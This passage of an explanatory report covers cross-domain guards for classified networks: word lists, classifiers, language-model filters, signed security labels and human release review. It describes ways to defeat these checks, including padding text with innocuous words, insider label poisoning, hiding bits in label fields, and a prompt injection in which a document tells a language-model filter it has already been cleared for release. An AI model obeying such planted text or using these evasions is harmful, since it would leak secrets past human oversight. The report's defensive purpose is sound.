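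Pictures can hide far more data. An uncompressed color photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, can carry at most 24 million bits, and the guard has no single correct version of it to rebuild. Rebuilding the file removes attachments and metadata but keeps the picture. Shrinking and recompressing the picture disturbs small variations in it, though a determined sender may be able to allow for that. The Canadian catalogue sets the suitably modest goal of "minimizing" steganographic data. Free text poses a similar problem, because the writer, whether a person or an AI model, can choose among many acceptable ways to phrase the same sentence.

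## Dirty-word searches and learned content filters

Rebuilding a file removes data hidden in its format, but not a secret typed into a permitted text field. Guards that pass free text therefore often run a dirty-word search, which scans outgoing data for listed words or patterns that suggest sensitive content. A guard normally releases an item because its label allows release. *Data Leakage Prevention for Secure Cross-Domain Information Exchange* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2017) explains that the search is meant to catch items with the wrong label.

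### Making and running a word list

The list for the forecaster's air base might begin with classification markings such as "SECRET", because a document that still has one has probably skipped a step in the release process. It would also include code names, the names of units and places whose involvement is secret, and patterns such as map coordinates. The classification guide is the natural source for the list, but it lists facts, so somebody has to work out which words would reveal each one. According to *Advanced Classification Lists (Dirty Word Lists) for Automatic Security Classification* (Engelstad, Hammer and colleagues, 2015), these lists are usually simple and configured by hand.

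Before it searches, the guard normalizes the text so that different ways of writing a word become identical. It converts capitals to lowercase, removes accents and rejoins words that a hyphen has split across two lines. It also has to replace look-alike characters. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin one, but computers store it as a different character, so swapping a single letter can hide a listed word from a guard that skips this step.

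If the guard then searches for strings of letters, "secret" stops every message that mentions a secretary, and "CIA" matches "special" and "social" once the text is in lower case. Matching whole words avoids this but misses plurals and compounds unless the list includes them. Some filters give each entry a weight and stop an item only when the total passes a threshold, so a message containing "airstrip" might pass unless it also names a secret unit.

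The list also needs maintenance. Staff should add a new operation's code name before anyone writes the first document about it, and delete the name when the operation becomes public so that the guard doesn't keep blocking press cuttings that mention it. They can test each change on past messages to see how many harmless ones it would have stopped. Deleting an entry means the guard no longer blocks that word, so it needs the same logging as any other change to the guard's configuration.

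### What a word list gets wrong

Suppose Thursday's secret departures belong to an operation code-named HARVEST, and the guard searches for that word. It will stop a canteen menu that lists harvest soup. Information Today described the same weakness in keyword screening of company email, which produces many false hits because the program cannot distinguish between senses of a word. The base can choose more unusual code names, but it can't rename its airstrips or officers, whose names may also be ordinary words.

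The same article pointed out that people can express one meaning in many different words, so a complete list would need every synonym. The forecaster's sentence, that cloud over the northern airstrip should clear in time for Thursday's departures, is even harder to catch because every word in it is ordinary in a weather report. A list with "Thursday" on it would stop nearly every weekly forecast. The secret is the connection between the day, the place and the aircraft, which a list of single words cannot represent.

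The list is also secret, because an adversary who obtained it would learn that something called HARVEST exists and which units and places are connected to it. It therefore has to stay on the high side, at the level of its most sensitive entry, and even there most users have no need to know about HARVEST. Scrambling the entries with a one-way hash helps only a little, because anyone who has the hashes can hash every word in a dictionary and an atlas and look for matches. Someone without the list can recover parts of it by submitting test messages and noting which ones the guard rejects. The ISSE guard's tool for checking drafts would make this easy.

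### Precision, recall and rare secrets

Engineers describe a filter's performance with two measures. Recall is the share of improper items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct:

recall = true alerts ÷ all improper items

precision = true alerts ÷ all alerts

If 10 of 10,000 outgoing messages are improper, a filter that catches 90 percent of the improper ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will produce 9 true alerts and about 500 false ones (5 percent of 9,990). Recall is 90 percent, but precision is 9 ÷ 509, or 1.8 percent. A reviewer has to read about 57 flagged messages for every real violation, and the filter misses the tenth violation, which gets out.

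Precision is low because the base rate of improper messages is tiny, so even a small error rate on harmless messages produces far more false alerts than true ones. Raising recall to 100 percent would increase precision only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.09 percent.

Accuracy, the share of all items that a filter sorts correctly, does not show this problem. A filter that passed everything would be 99.9 percent accurate, compared with about 95 percent for this one, yet it would catch nothing. Many published results for security classifiers are accuracy figures and can mislead in the same way.

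Whether 500 false alarms are too many depends on what the office did before. If people used to read all 10,000 messages, reading only the 509 flagged ones cuts their reading by 95 percent but lets one violation out. If they keep reading everything, they can use the alerts to decide which 509 messages to read more carefully. If nobody read the messages before, the office has to find someone to read 509 of them, and that person will soon expect every alert to be false.

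Some systems reach very low false-alarm rates. Sariçiçek and Dener (2026), in *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, describe one by Hart and colleagues for protecting company documents. Its basic version wrongly flagged 87.2 percent of documents that had nothing to do with the company. Adding a second classifier, which used extra information about each document, brought this below 0.1 percent, and the system still missed fewer than 3 percent of confidential documents. Kongsgård and colleagues' *An Internal/Insider Threat Score for Data Loss Prevention and Detection* (2017) calls scanners of outgoing traffic "plagued with a high false positive rate" and proposes combining their alerts over time into one score per insider. Twenty alerts about a clerk in a month are harder to dismiss as false alarms than a single alert. The score helps to find a persistent thief, but it comes too late to stop a secret that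 leaves in a single message.

### An early test of language-processing filters

*Genoa TIE, Advanced Boundary Controller Experiment* (Monteith, 2001) measured how effective two kinds of filter were in an automated guard. Syntactic filters worked on the form of the text, and the others used natural language processing to analyze its meaning. The guard controlled what passed between the separate enclaves of Project Genoa, a program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to build software that would help the country's top leaders head off international crises early.

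Language-processing filters of that period worked from rules. In the version that Information Today described, a program turned an organization's policy into a representation of its meaning, then did the same with each outgoing message. In principle, such a filter could recognize a rephrased secret that word lists would miss.

A filter of either kind can also back up a human reviewer. If a reviewer misses two violations in ten, a filter misses one in ten, and their mistakes are independent, two in a hundred get past both. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, because both people and programs have trouble spotting a secret in bland wording, so the gain would be smaller.

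### Learning the list from documents

Engineers can have a program learn which words go with which classification level from documents that people have already classified, instead of asking staff to think of suspicious words. In the simplest version, the program gives each word a positive weight if it is more common in secret documents and a negative weight if it is more common in unclassified ones. It then classifies a new document by adding up the weights of its words and comparing the total with a threshold.

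Brown and Charlebois (2010), in *Security classification using automated learning (SCALE)*, published what they believed were the first accuracy figures for this method. They tested it at Canada's defense research agency on hundreds of declassified American documents, and it labeled close to 80 percent correctly. When they let the program leave a document unlabeled if it could not reach a satisfactory decision, accuracy on the documents it did label rose above 90 percent. Hammer, Kongsgård and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Security Classification by Machine Learning for Cross-Domain Information Exchange*, also reported promising results and saw the method as a tool to help people choose the right label.

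Learned filters are also hard for people to interpret. The program may produce thousands of weighted words, and some of the most effective methods produce nothing a person could interpret. Engelstad and colleagues therefore made the program discard nearly all of its words and keep a short list. An officer can review the list, remove any entry that makes no sense, and later understand why the guard stopped a message.

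Kyrre Wahl Kongsgård worked on these classifiers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and wrote a doctoral thesis on them. Existing systems rely on users to label each file. According to the University of Oslo's (2017) announcement of the thesis, this assumes that the user means no harm and always picks the correct label. A classifier that predicts the level from the text lets the guard check the user's label. But Kongsgård and colleagues warned that naive versions are open to manipulation, and the adding-up method shows how this could work. Suppose "convoy" has a weight of 2, "airstrip" and "departures" have 1.5 each, and the guard stops anything that scores 4 or more. A sentence with all three words scores 5. If "soup" and "birthday" each have a weight of –1, a sender can lower the total to 3 by adding those two words, and the guard will no longer stop the text.

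The owner can block this trick by scoring each sentence separately or by ignoring negative weights, but either change causes more false alarms. If the classifier keeps training on files that users have labeled, an insider can also use a slower attack, marking sensitive files as unclassified for months until the classifier learns to treat their vocabulary as harmless.

Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues (2016), in *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments*, also looked at what happens when someone summarizes a secret document, rewrites it or pastes a paragraph of it into a new file. They noted that few researchers had measured how well classifiers detect such text. In their scheme, the guard records which documents come into a working area, and the classifier uses that record to assess what goes out. If the forecaster's workspace has received one secret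 flight schedule, the guard can look for signs of that schedule and doesn't have to recognize every secret in the air force. The scheme was useful on a real collection of classified and unclassified documents, but it can't help with a secret that never entered the workspace as a document.

### What the classifiers learn from

Outside researchers usually can't train classifiers on text that is currently secret. *DISC*, a paper presenting a dataset for this research, explains that such datasets consist of public, declassified or leaked documents. A classifier trained on them therefore learns what was sensitive decades ago or in the particular files that leaked.

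A classifier may also learn a document's subject instead of its secrecy. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) examined nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s and found that those about international negotiations, military operations and high-level communications were more likely to be classified. Subject is a useful clue in an archive, but at an air base nearly every document is about military operations, including those that are allowed to leave. Brown and Charlebois found their classifier highly sensitive to both a document's topic and changes in security policy, so a system that worked well last year could do badly after a new operation or a new classification guide.

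The human labels are also an unreliable standard. Brown and Charlebois cite expert testimony to the US Congress that about half of military-related government documents were overclassified. A program that matched those labels perfectly would be scored as 100 percent accurate even though it repeated the overclassification.

### Language models as release filters

Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, depend much less on particular words. They can match "departures" with "the planes leave", and some can apply a written rule to a sentence without training on classified examples. They are therefore the first filters with a realistic chance of flagging the forecaster's sentence, at least if someone specifies that the flight times are secret.

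Their measured results vary widely. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton (2025) used DeBERTa, a language model suited to sorting text, on declassified documents from the DISC collection. It correctly identified just over 70 percent of the Top Secret documents and put the rest at too low a level. A guard would still have stopped those it labeled Secret. Sariçiçek and Dener built a more elaborate classifier on a larger version of DeBERTa and first removed the classification markings from the documents so that the program could not rely on them. It was 96 percent accurate on leaked diplomatic cables and 92 percent accurate on declassified diplomatic records.

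Sariçiçek and Dener also trained three general-purpose text-generating language models for the same task, and none scored above 64.5 percent. They call this gap structural. But the three models were small and about two years old, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, tested whether two models without special training could identify "deliberative" sentences, which contain officials' opinions and advice from before a decision. US agencies may withhold such material when answering Freedom of Information Act requests. The test used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents, of which 29 percent were deliberative. One model was small enough to run on a single graphics card inside an isolated network, which matters because an agency often can't send unreviewed documents to an outside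 company. The other was a commercial model from Google.

| Model and method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Local model, plain question | 46% | 71% |
| Local model, reasoning steps and difficult examples | 80% | 54% |
| Local model, majority vote of up to three runs | 40% | 77% |
| Google model, plain question | 81% | 55% |
| Google model, reasoning steps and difficult examples | 76% | 56% |

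With the best instructions, the local model came very close to the commercial one. But the instructions that raised the local model's recall by 34 points lowered the Google model's by 5. Asking the local model the same question several times made it miss more. In a related setup, where one run criticized another's answer and a third settled disagreements, the later runs overturned 476 correct decisions to flag a sentence. An agency could hardly have predicted these results without testing its own model on its own documents, and it would have to test again after each update.

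The local model's precision would be much lower in a guard, where improper messages are rarer. At 80 percent recall and 54 percent precision, the model wrongly flagged about 27 percent of the harmless sentences. If it performed the same way on the 10,000 messages above, it would catch 8 of the 10 improper ones and raise about 2,700 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 0.3 percent. The numbers would not carry over exactly, because detecting opinions is different from detecting military secrets, but precision measured on a collection rich in sensitive text will always overstate a filter's precision on ordinary traffic.

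### The State Department's cables

The US State Department has used machine learning to help decide which diplomatic cables to release. Cables become public after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to exempt them, and there are too many for people to read. The department trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions. According to the American Historical Association, the model sorts cables into those with nothing left to protect, those with something to protect, and those it cannot classify, but it does not understand what it sorts. An official told FedScoop (*How the State Department used AI and machine learning*) that the model's decisions matched those of human reviewers 97 to 99 percent of the time on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. The department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume that people had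 to read by 80 percent. The department kept human reviewers to check quality, review cables the model could not classify confidently, and notice shifts in the cables' topics.

Department slides published by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, give more detail on a later batch. At first the model was confident about only 61 percent of the cables. After human checks and retraining, the department accepted its decisions on 80 percent and left the rest to people. Reviewers then checked 2,037 of the cables the model had declassified and agreed with 99.5 percent of the decisions.

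That is a good result, but less impressive than it looks. The department declassified 98 percent of the batch, so a program that released everything would have agreed with the reviewers 98 percent of the time. The model decided four-fifths of the cables and disagreed with the reviewers on half a percent of those, or 0.4 percent of the batch, while the department exempted 2 percent. If every disagreement was over a cable that should have stayed secret, the model was releasing about one in six of the cables that needed protection. The department may reasonably accept that for 25-year-old telegrams in exchange for the time it saves, but the same error rate would probably be harder to accept in a guard, which handles current secrets.

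Unlike the diplomats of the 1990s, a spy or malicious software on a Secret network would also try to fool the classifier. Sariçiçek and Dener describe tests by Kesenek and colleagues in which small changes to the characters in a document cut one neural network's accuracy from about 99.5 percent to 55 percent. A classifier designed to withstand this particular trick, partly by correcting spelling, still scored above 90 percent.

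Unlike word lists, models that follow written instructions can be misled by instructions in the documents they review. The model receives the filter's instructions and the document as one stretch of text, so a document can include a sentence stating that a security officer has already cleared it and that the right answer is "release". Developers train models to ignore such sentences, but nobody can list all the wordings that might work. Models can also fail on honest input. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025), which tested whether models follow a company's rules on who may see which data, found that none did so consistently, even with simplified rules. Newer models may well do better, but a guard's owner needs to know how often they fail on messages written by an adversary, and an average score on someone else's test does not measure that.

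The owner can still use a language model safely if the model can only hold items back or send them to a reviewer, and every other check still applies. A document that the model wrongly passes then gets no further than it would have without the model. False alarms take up time, but the model may catch items that the other checks miss. In the State Department's arrangement, no person reads most of the cables because the model has confidently marked them for release. This saves far more labor, but a cable that the model confidently marks for release by mistake goes out unread.

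## Machine-readable labels and trusted marking

An item's security label is machine-readable data that gives its classification and handling limits. Word searches and classifiers check the decision that somebody has already recorded in this label. Even a guard that reads all labels perfectly relies on whoever wrote them to have labeled the items correctly.

A marking, such as the word "SECRET" at the top of a page, is there for people to read. *XMPP and Security Labels* (2026), by Isode, a company that sells military messaging software, describes a marking as the version of a label that users see. Software could search the page for "SECRET", but it would also match the word in the title of a spy novel. A label puts the same information in fixed fields, so software can read it without interpreting the page's text.

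Malicious software can still copy an ordinary label from one document to another, such as from an "unclassified" lunch menu to a war plan. Binding prevents this by tying the label to one exact item, usually with a digital signature. The signing software computes a hash of the item, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one letter. It puts the hash and the label in one record and signs the record with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signed record. The signature has to cover both the hash and the label, because otherwise an attacker could replace the label or move it to another item.

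### The NATO and American standards

NATO's STANAG 4774 sets the syntax of a label, and STANAG 4778 sets out how to bind it to data. Isode (2026) gives an example of a label from CWIX 2025, a multinational trial held in June 2025. The label lists the policy it follows (CWIX25), the classification (SECRET), one handling limit (releasable to Australia), a creation date and a review date nine years later. The policy name matters because each organization defines its own levels and limits. Some limits narrow the readership within a level. For example, NATO's ATOMAL category restricts an item to people cleared for atomic information.

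NATO's binding standard, *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), covers bindings of different types and strengths and makes digital signatures optional. An unsigned binding records which label belongs to which item but doesn't stop anyone from changing either, so a guard's owner should require signatures. Another standard, STANAG 5636, requires a core set of metadata on all NATO information. According to Hagemann, Klotz and Gießel's *Enabling the Transfer of Large Files Across Security Domains* (2025), this set includes a STANAG 4774 label, and STANAG 4778 governs how to bind it.

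American intelligence agencies have had their own schema since the late 1990s. *Information Security Marking Metadata*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines labels for whole documents and their parts. Programs can use the labels to print the banners on each page and to reject combinations that the rules forbid. The latest public release came out in November 2021 and was revised a year later. A companion specification, *XML Data Encoding Specification for Trusted Data Format*, binds the labels to the data. ODNI hopes this will automate some of the exchange decisions people now make.

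Some newer formats put the label and an encrypted copy of the item in the same file. To open it, the reader's software has to get the key from a server, which can check the label against the reader's clearance before sending the key. *Data Centric Security Engineering Report* (Balaban, 2021) describes a trial of encrypted map data with NATO labels and a key server. A key server lets the owner refuse the key to new readers even after copies of the file have spread. However, a guard can't inspect an encrypted item unless it also has the key, and if it passes the item unopened, it relies entirely on the label.

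Until recently the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) were developing a separate standard, ACP-240. Kille (2026), in *Convergence of NATO & CCEB DCS Standards*, reports that early in 2026 their joint communications board fully aligned its rules on labels and access control with NATO's. In May the two groups met to plan common standards for encryption and key servers, which are still to come. Kille is Isode's chief executive and has products to sell, but American officials are promoting the standard too. According to AFCEA's *What the J6 Wants You To Know* (2026), Jenniffer Minks of the US Joint Staff told a conference in June that she would like to show ACP-240 to every acquisition authority in the Defense Department. The National Security Agency also lists two of the encrypting formats in its security guidelines, according to *Trusted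 Data Format Highlighted as Interoperability Standard* (2026), a press release from Virtru, which sells tools for them.

### How a guard decides

Wrona, Oudkerk and Hallingstad (2010), in *Designing medium assurance XML-labelling guards for NATO*, described a guard that would automate exchanges between networks by reading labels. Products differ in the details, but a careful guard of this kind would work through the following steps:

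1. Verify the signature. The guard checks it with the signer's public key and confirms that the certificate linking the key to that person or program is still valid.
2. Confirm that the signature covers this exact item. The guard computes the hash of the file it received and compares it with the hash in the signed record.
3. Check that the signer may assign this label. A forecaster might have authority to label weather reports as unclassified, but not flight schedules.
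4. Translate the label into the local policy, using a table of equivalent levels and limits.
5. Compare the classification and handling limits with what the destination may hold.
6. Pass the item if every check succeeds. Otherwise block it, or quarantine it if a person might be able to resolve the problem, as with a label that has no translation.

The comparison with the destination is less simple than it looks. Suppose a label has classification c, a set H of special categories such as ATOMAL, and a set R of countries that may see the item. The destination network may hold material up to level c_D, has approval for the categories in H_D, and has users from the countries in N_D. The guard may release the item only if all three of these conditions hold:

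c ≤ c_D,  H ⊆ H_D,  N_D ⊆ R

R has to include every country whose people have access to the network. If an item is releasable to Australia but not to New Zealand, an Australian may read it, but a network shared by Australians and New Zealanders must not receive it.

Isode's own guard avoids this logic and passes an item only if its label exactly matches one on a list. Exact matching is easier to verify, but the list can become long. One of Isode's sample labels is releasable to nine recipients (eight countries and the European Union's diplomatic service). There are 511 ways to choose one or more of the nine, and the guard will block any combination its owner forgot to list.

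The label also gives malicious software somewhere to hide data. Isode's sample label records its creation and review dates to the second. Software that could choose any second within a year for each date could hide almost 50 bits, nearly as much as a whole truck report. Many signature schemes also use a random number, which malicious signing software could replace with a message. The guard can close both channels by checking the label and signature, removing them, and attaching its own.

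Three versions of the forecaster's weather report could reach the guard. The forecaster has signed a label for each, stating that it is unclassified and releasable to the relief organization. The correct report does not mention Thursday's departures. The altered report also left them out when the forecaster signed it, but malicious software put the sentence about them back before the file reached the guard. The mislabeled report still contains the sentence because the forecaster forgot to remove it before signing.

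| Check | Correct report | Altered report | Mislabeled report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature is valid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signature covers this exact item | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Signer may assign this label | Yes | Not reached | Yes |
| Label translates into local policy | Yes | Not reached | Yes |
| Destination may hold the item | Yes | Not reached | Yes |
| Result | Released | Quarantined | **Released** |

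The guard releases the mislabeled report because the signature shows only that the forecaster chose the label and that nobody has changed the file since, not that the label is correct. A content check might still catch the sentence, though a word list probably wouldn't.

Even if the forecaster is careful, malicious software on the forecaster's computer could show the clean version on the screen and send the other one for signing. Gjertsen (2013), in *Concept for trusted binding of metadata to data*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, proposes moving the signing step to a trusted unit outside the ordinary system, with its own terminal. The aim is "what you see is what you mark". Gjertsen adds that hidden information in Word and PowerPoint files makes this difficult, because the signature covers that information too.

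### Why labels are harder to trust than guards

Kongsgård and colleagues argue that engineers can build guards with high assurance, meaning strong evidence that they work correctly, but that equally strong evidence that the labels are correct is much harder to get. The accuracy of the labels therefore limits the safety of any transfer that relies on them, however much money is spent on the guard.

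According to Gjertsen's report, evaluators can examine a guard closely because it does a narrow job, but the labels it checks come from large, ordinary system-high networks. A user who labels a harmless file on such a network can't be sure that the software hasn't included something secret in it. Multilevel systems could label everything reliably, but Gjertsen expected them to remain rare because of the cost of evaluating them.

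Nordbotten, Mancini and colleagues (2015) similarly conclude in *Information sharing across security domains* that cryptography can show that a label is authentic, but that making sure it was correct in the first place is a more fundamental problem. They still favor guards that read labels over simpler filters for most two-way transfers. Such guards give much better protection against a dishonest insider or targeted malware if the labels are trustworthy, but otherwise the insider only has to attach a label that permits release.

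The argument is convincing, but the contrast with guards is smaller in practice than in principle. Nordbotten and colleagues surveyed existing products and found that most ran on operating systems evaluated only at EAL4, the fourth of seven levels on an international scale. An owner may therefore have a guard of limited assurance as well as unreliable labels. The three publications also come from the same Norwegian institute and share some authors, so they don't independently confirm one another. Still, the central point follows from what a signature does and doesn't depend on a survey.

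### Who or what assigns the label

A document's author is the obvious person to label it, because the author usually knows what it contains and why it might be sensitive. But authors make mistakes, and a dishonest one can choose a low label. Hammer and colleagues report that most data on a defense network has no label and that people find labeling slow and laborious. Software can make labeling quicker. Isode's mail program, for example, offers common labels in a drop-down menu and grays out the countries that the policy does not allow for Secret material. This prevents invalid labels, but an author can still choose a valid label that is wrong for the document.

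A trusted application can take some of the labelling decision away from the author. Kongsgård, Nordbotten and Fauskanger (2015), in *Policy-based labelling*, propose a program that assigns labels according to written rules. The rules can use the document's content, what the user or application requested, which information has flowed into the work, and the wider context. At the air base, the program might label a report as unclassified only if the forecaster asks for that label, the content checks pass, and no secret flight schedule has entered the forecaster's workspace. The forecaster then couldn't get the label through a lie or a mistake alone, but someone would still have to write the rules and protect the program.

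Labeling by origin gives every output of one approved process the same label. Its strongest form uses what Gjertsen calls a single-level module, a part of the system that handles information of only one classification. Suppose the base has a weather station that receives only public satellite data and readings from its own unclassified instruments. The station has never had access to a secret, so it cannot leak one, even if its software is faulty or malicious. A small trusted component can therefore sign everything the station produces as unclassified, without anyone reviewing each output.

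The signed readings can then go up to the Secret network and come back out. Gjertsen describes signed items as "self-protected" because an untrusted system cannot alter them without breaking the signature. The guard can therefore recognize harmless data on a Secret network without trusting the network. But software on the Secret network can still choose which readings to export. If it picks one of 1,024 signed readings, the choice can carry 10 bits of information, even though every reading is genuine and unclassified.

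Origin is weaker evidence that data is harmless when the process that produced it has access to secrets. The program that writes the truck reports runs on the Secret network, so the owner has to trust its code or limit its output, as the six-field format does. Also, if an official wrongly approves a weather station at the officially unused airstrip as an unclassified source, every reading it produces will have the wrong label.

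A classifier can assign labels when nobody knows a document's origin, but this is riskier than using one to double-check a label. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 16,000 leaked US diplomatic cables. A simple model that weighs words was 99 percent accurate on the raw cables, but many of them still contained markings, such as "(S)" at the start of a secret paragraph. When the researchers removed the markings, accuracy fell to 86 percent. The model had relied largely on labels that officials had already assigned, which an unlabeled document would not have.

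The most accurate model, a language model called BERT, labeled 89 percent of the cleaned cables correctly and caught 87 percent of the sensitive ones. If it assigned the labels for a guard, about 130 of every 1,000 sensitive cables would get a label that let them out. The model could read only 256 tokens (words or parts of words) from each cable, while the median sensitive cable had 276 words, so a model that read the whole text might do better. The researchers also counted "for official use only" cables as non-sensitive, which would be the wrong choice for a guard that releases data to the public internet.

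American defense planners expect people to do much of the labeling for now. The NSA's *Data Pillar* puts manual tagging in Phase Two of the Defense Department's security program and automated tagging in Phase Three, which the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) classes as advanced. The guidance also calls for regular audits of tag accuracy. In one of its scenarios, somebody labels a sensitive dataset as public, and a routine check raises an alert in time to restrict access. An audit like this helps with data that stays on the network, but data passing through a guard has to be checked before release.

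### Over-marking and labels for parts of a document

Labels can also be too high. Gjertsen explains that on a Secret system-high network, automatic labeling has to mark everything as Secret, even the lunch menu, and a person has to lower the label before the guard will let the item out. Over-marking takes up staff time and can indirectly release secrets, because staff who lower hundreds of unnecessary labels a week are likely to do it out of habit and will eventually lower a label that was correct.

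Labeling parts of a document separately reduces the problem. STANAG 4778 allows this, and software can then work out a label for the whole, a step covered by ODNI's *Rollup Guidance for ISM*. The usual logic is to take the highest classification of any part and allow only the readers whom every part allows. If one paragraph is releasable to Australia and New Zealand and another only to Australia, the whole document is releasable only to Australia. (A collection sometimes needs a higher label than any of its parts, which this rule would miss.)

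In the original weather report, the sentence about Thursday makes the whole document Secret. If each part has its own label, a program can remove that sentence and offer the rest for release. A trusted person or program then has to sign the shortened report again. Signing each paragraph separately would avoid the second signature, but it would let an attacker change the meaning by rearranging genuine paragraphs or leaving one out.

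Splitting a large file raises a similar difficulty. Hagemann and colleagues used a German gateway whose security hardware could not check files over 400 megabytes, so they split a 660-megabyte test file and rejoined the pieces on the low side. Software there compared the rebuilt file's hash with the original's. This check detects missing or damaged pieces, but it cannot stop a leak because it happens after the data has left the high side.

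## Human review before release

A signed label shows who judged an item fit to leave. For most documents on a system-high network, a person makes that judgment by reading the document. The Director of Central Intelligence's manual *Protecting Sensitive Compartmented Information Within Information Systems* (2000), usually cited as DCID 6/3, called this a "reliable human review". American intelligence agencies have since replaced the manual, but it remains useful because it specifies what a reviewer has to know and do.

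### What makes a review reliable

Under DCID 6/3, an authorized person had to read any human-readable output before it left the system's security boundary and check that its markings were correct. The reviewer had to be "knowledgeable enough about the data to determine the presence of improper data". A careful security officer who knew nothing about the air base's flights could not have reliably reviewed the forecaster's weather report.

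The reviewer also needed clearance and formal access approval for the information under review, since an unchecked file could contain anything on the system.

Finally, the review had to be detailed enough for the reviewer to accept responsibility for releasing the data to its recipient. The official who authorized the system set the level of detail, so in principle that official could require only a quick check and leave the reviewer responsible for anything the reviewer missed.

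The Director of Central Intelligence required reviewers to check headers, footers, notes, hidden text, edited text, control characters and every layer of a picture. The six people who missed the hidden tab in the Northern Ireland police spreadsheet did not meet this standard, even if they read the visible tab carefully.

For large volumes of output, the manual allowed reviewers to verify the markings on a random or representative sample. But on most systems, discs and tapes could carry a lower classification only after a review of their entire contents. The authorizing official could also approve sending unreviewed output to people without access to the system. This approval could cover one release or a whole release procedure.

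### The reviewer's place in an automated guard

The current American control for human review is AC-4(9) in the NIST catalogue, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has an equivalent. Each organization decides which data flows need review and under what conditions. Human review can replace the automatic filters or supplement them. Unlike DCID 6/3, the control doesn't specify what reviewers must know or how closely they must read.

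The Defense Department's *Application Layer Gateway Security Requirements Guide* (STIG Viewer, 2025) requires the guard to display the item as the program that created it would, then wait for the reviewer's response before doing anything with it. The reviewer can reject or forward the item but cannot bypass any of the other filters, so the word search can still stop a document marked "SECRET" that a reviewer approves by mistake.

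Native display makes an item easier to understand, because the reviewer sees a chart instead of a page of numbers. But it also hides whatever the original program hides, such as a hidden tab or the text under a black rectangle. A guard could therefore meet this requirement without showing the reviewer everything that DCID 6/3 required people to check. The guard's owner can largely solve this by having the format filters rebuild the file first and showing the reviewer the rebuilt version.

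### A transfer by hand

Where there is no guard, someone has to copy the data onto a disc and carry it across. The older American procedure for contractors, *trusted download*, described only one method as "SAFE": print the document, have a knowledgeable user review the paper, and scan it into the less classified system. Printing removes metadata, deleted text and attachments, but the method is slow, and the recipient gets a picture of the text instead of a text file.

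The procedure accepted electronic copies as a manageable risk. Suppose the air base's guard is out of service, and the forecaster has to send the redacted weather report on a disc. Under the old procedure, the transfer would go roughly as follows:

1. Take a factory-fresh disc, and create an empty folder on the Secret system so that no stray files travel with the report.
2. Convert the report to permitted formats and put the files in the folder.
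3. Read every file in full. If a text file is too long for a simple text editor, open it in Word and turn on the display of hidden text, tracked changes, comments and footnotes. Check the file names too, since "Thursday_departures.txt" would reveal something before anyone opened it.
4. Check that the files do not reveal more together than they do separately.
5. Copy the files to the disc and write-protect it immediately.
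6. List the disc's contents and compare each file with the original. If the disc contains anything unintended, treat it as classified.
7. Label the disc with its new classification, and record what left, who was involved and the date.

Most of these steps prevent clerical errors, such as copying the wrong file. Only steps 3 and 4 require someone to judge what the content reveals.

Reviewers cannot read compiled code, so they read a program's source code instead, and staff on the low side compile it again. Databases go out as text for the same reason, and compressed archives have to be unpacked.

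DCSA (2020) calls the procedure "assured file transfer" and keeps most of these steps. According to DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, only an authorized data transfer agent may copy data from a classified system to removable media, a security manager or representative must enable that permission, and a high-to-low transfer also requires a second authorized person in the room.

Australia separates review from copying more clearly than the old American procedure, which left both to the same knowledgeable user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require a "trustworthy source", such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, to review and authorize all data leaving Secret and Top Secret systems and to sign the approved data digitally. Whoever makes the copy then validates the signature, searches all the text for keywords and checks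 the markings. A file altered after approval will fail the signature check. Data that fails any check goes into quarantine until someone reviews it.

The Australian rules also require staff to verify the whole transfer log for Secret and Top Secret systems at least once a month. Each entry should ideally record who authorized the transfer and why. The monthly check can expose a pattern of misuse that no single transfer would reveal, but only after the data has left.

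Under the Australian rules, a trustworthy source can be a system if the chief information security officer has verified and authorized it, so software may sign an export that no person has read. The rule on accountability covers only human users. If the software made a mistake, responsibility would presumably fall on the officer who authorized it.

### How much one person can read

At 250 words a minute for six hours, a reviewer can read 90,000 words a day:

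250 × 60 × 6 = 90,000

That is about the length of a novel. The figure is optimistic for release review because it leaves no time to consult the classification guide, open hidden layers or write up a decision.

Owners can reduce the reading by having people review only the items that a filter quarantines, or only a sample. Take the earlier example of 10,000 outgoing messages, of which 10 are improper, and a filter that flags 509 messages and catches 9 of the improper ones. If each message has 300 words, the choices compare as follows:

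| What people read | Messages | Days of reading | Improper messages in front of a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 10,000 | 33 | 10 |
| Quarantined messages | 509 | 1.7 | 9 |
| A 1% random sample | 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 on average |

Recording each decision would add 28 working days to the first row, even at one minute per message. Reviewing only the quarantined messages is by far the most efficient use of reviewers' time here, but it depends entirely on the filter, because no reviewer will see the forecaster's sentence about Thursday if the filter cannot recognize it.

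By 2006 the US Department of Energy had re-examined more than 35 million pages at the National Archives to look for nuclear secrets. At 300 words a page, one person would need about 117,000 working days, or roughly 500 years, to read every word.

### What a sample can find

If reviewers read a random fraction f of the records and k of the records are bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad record is approximately:

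1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

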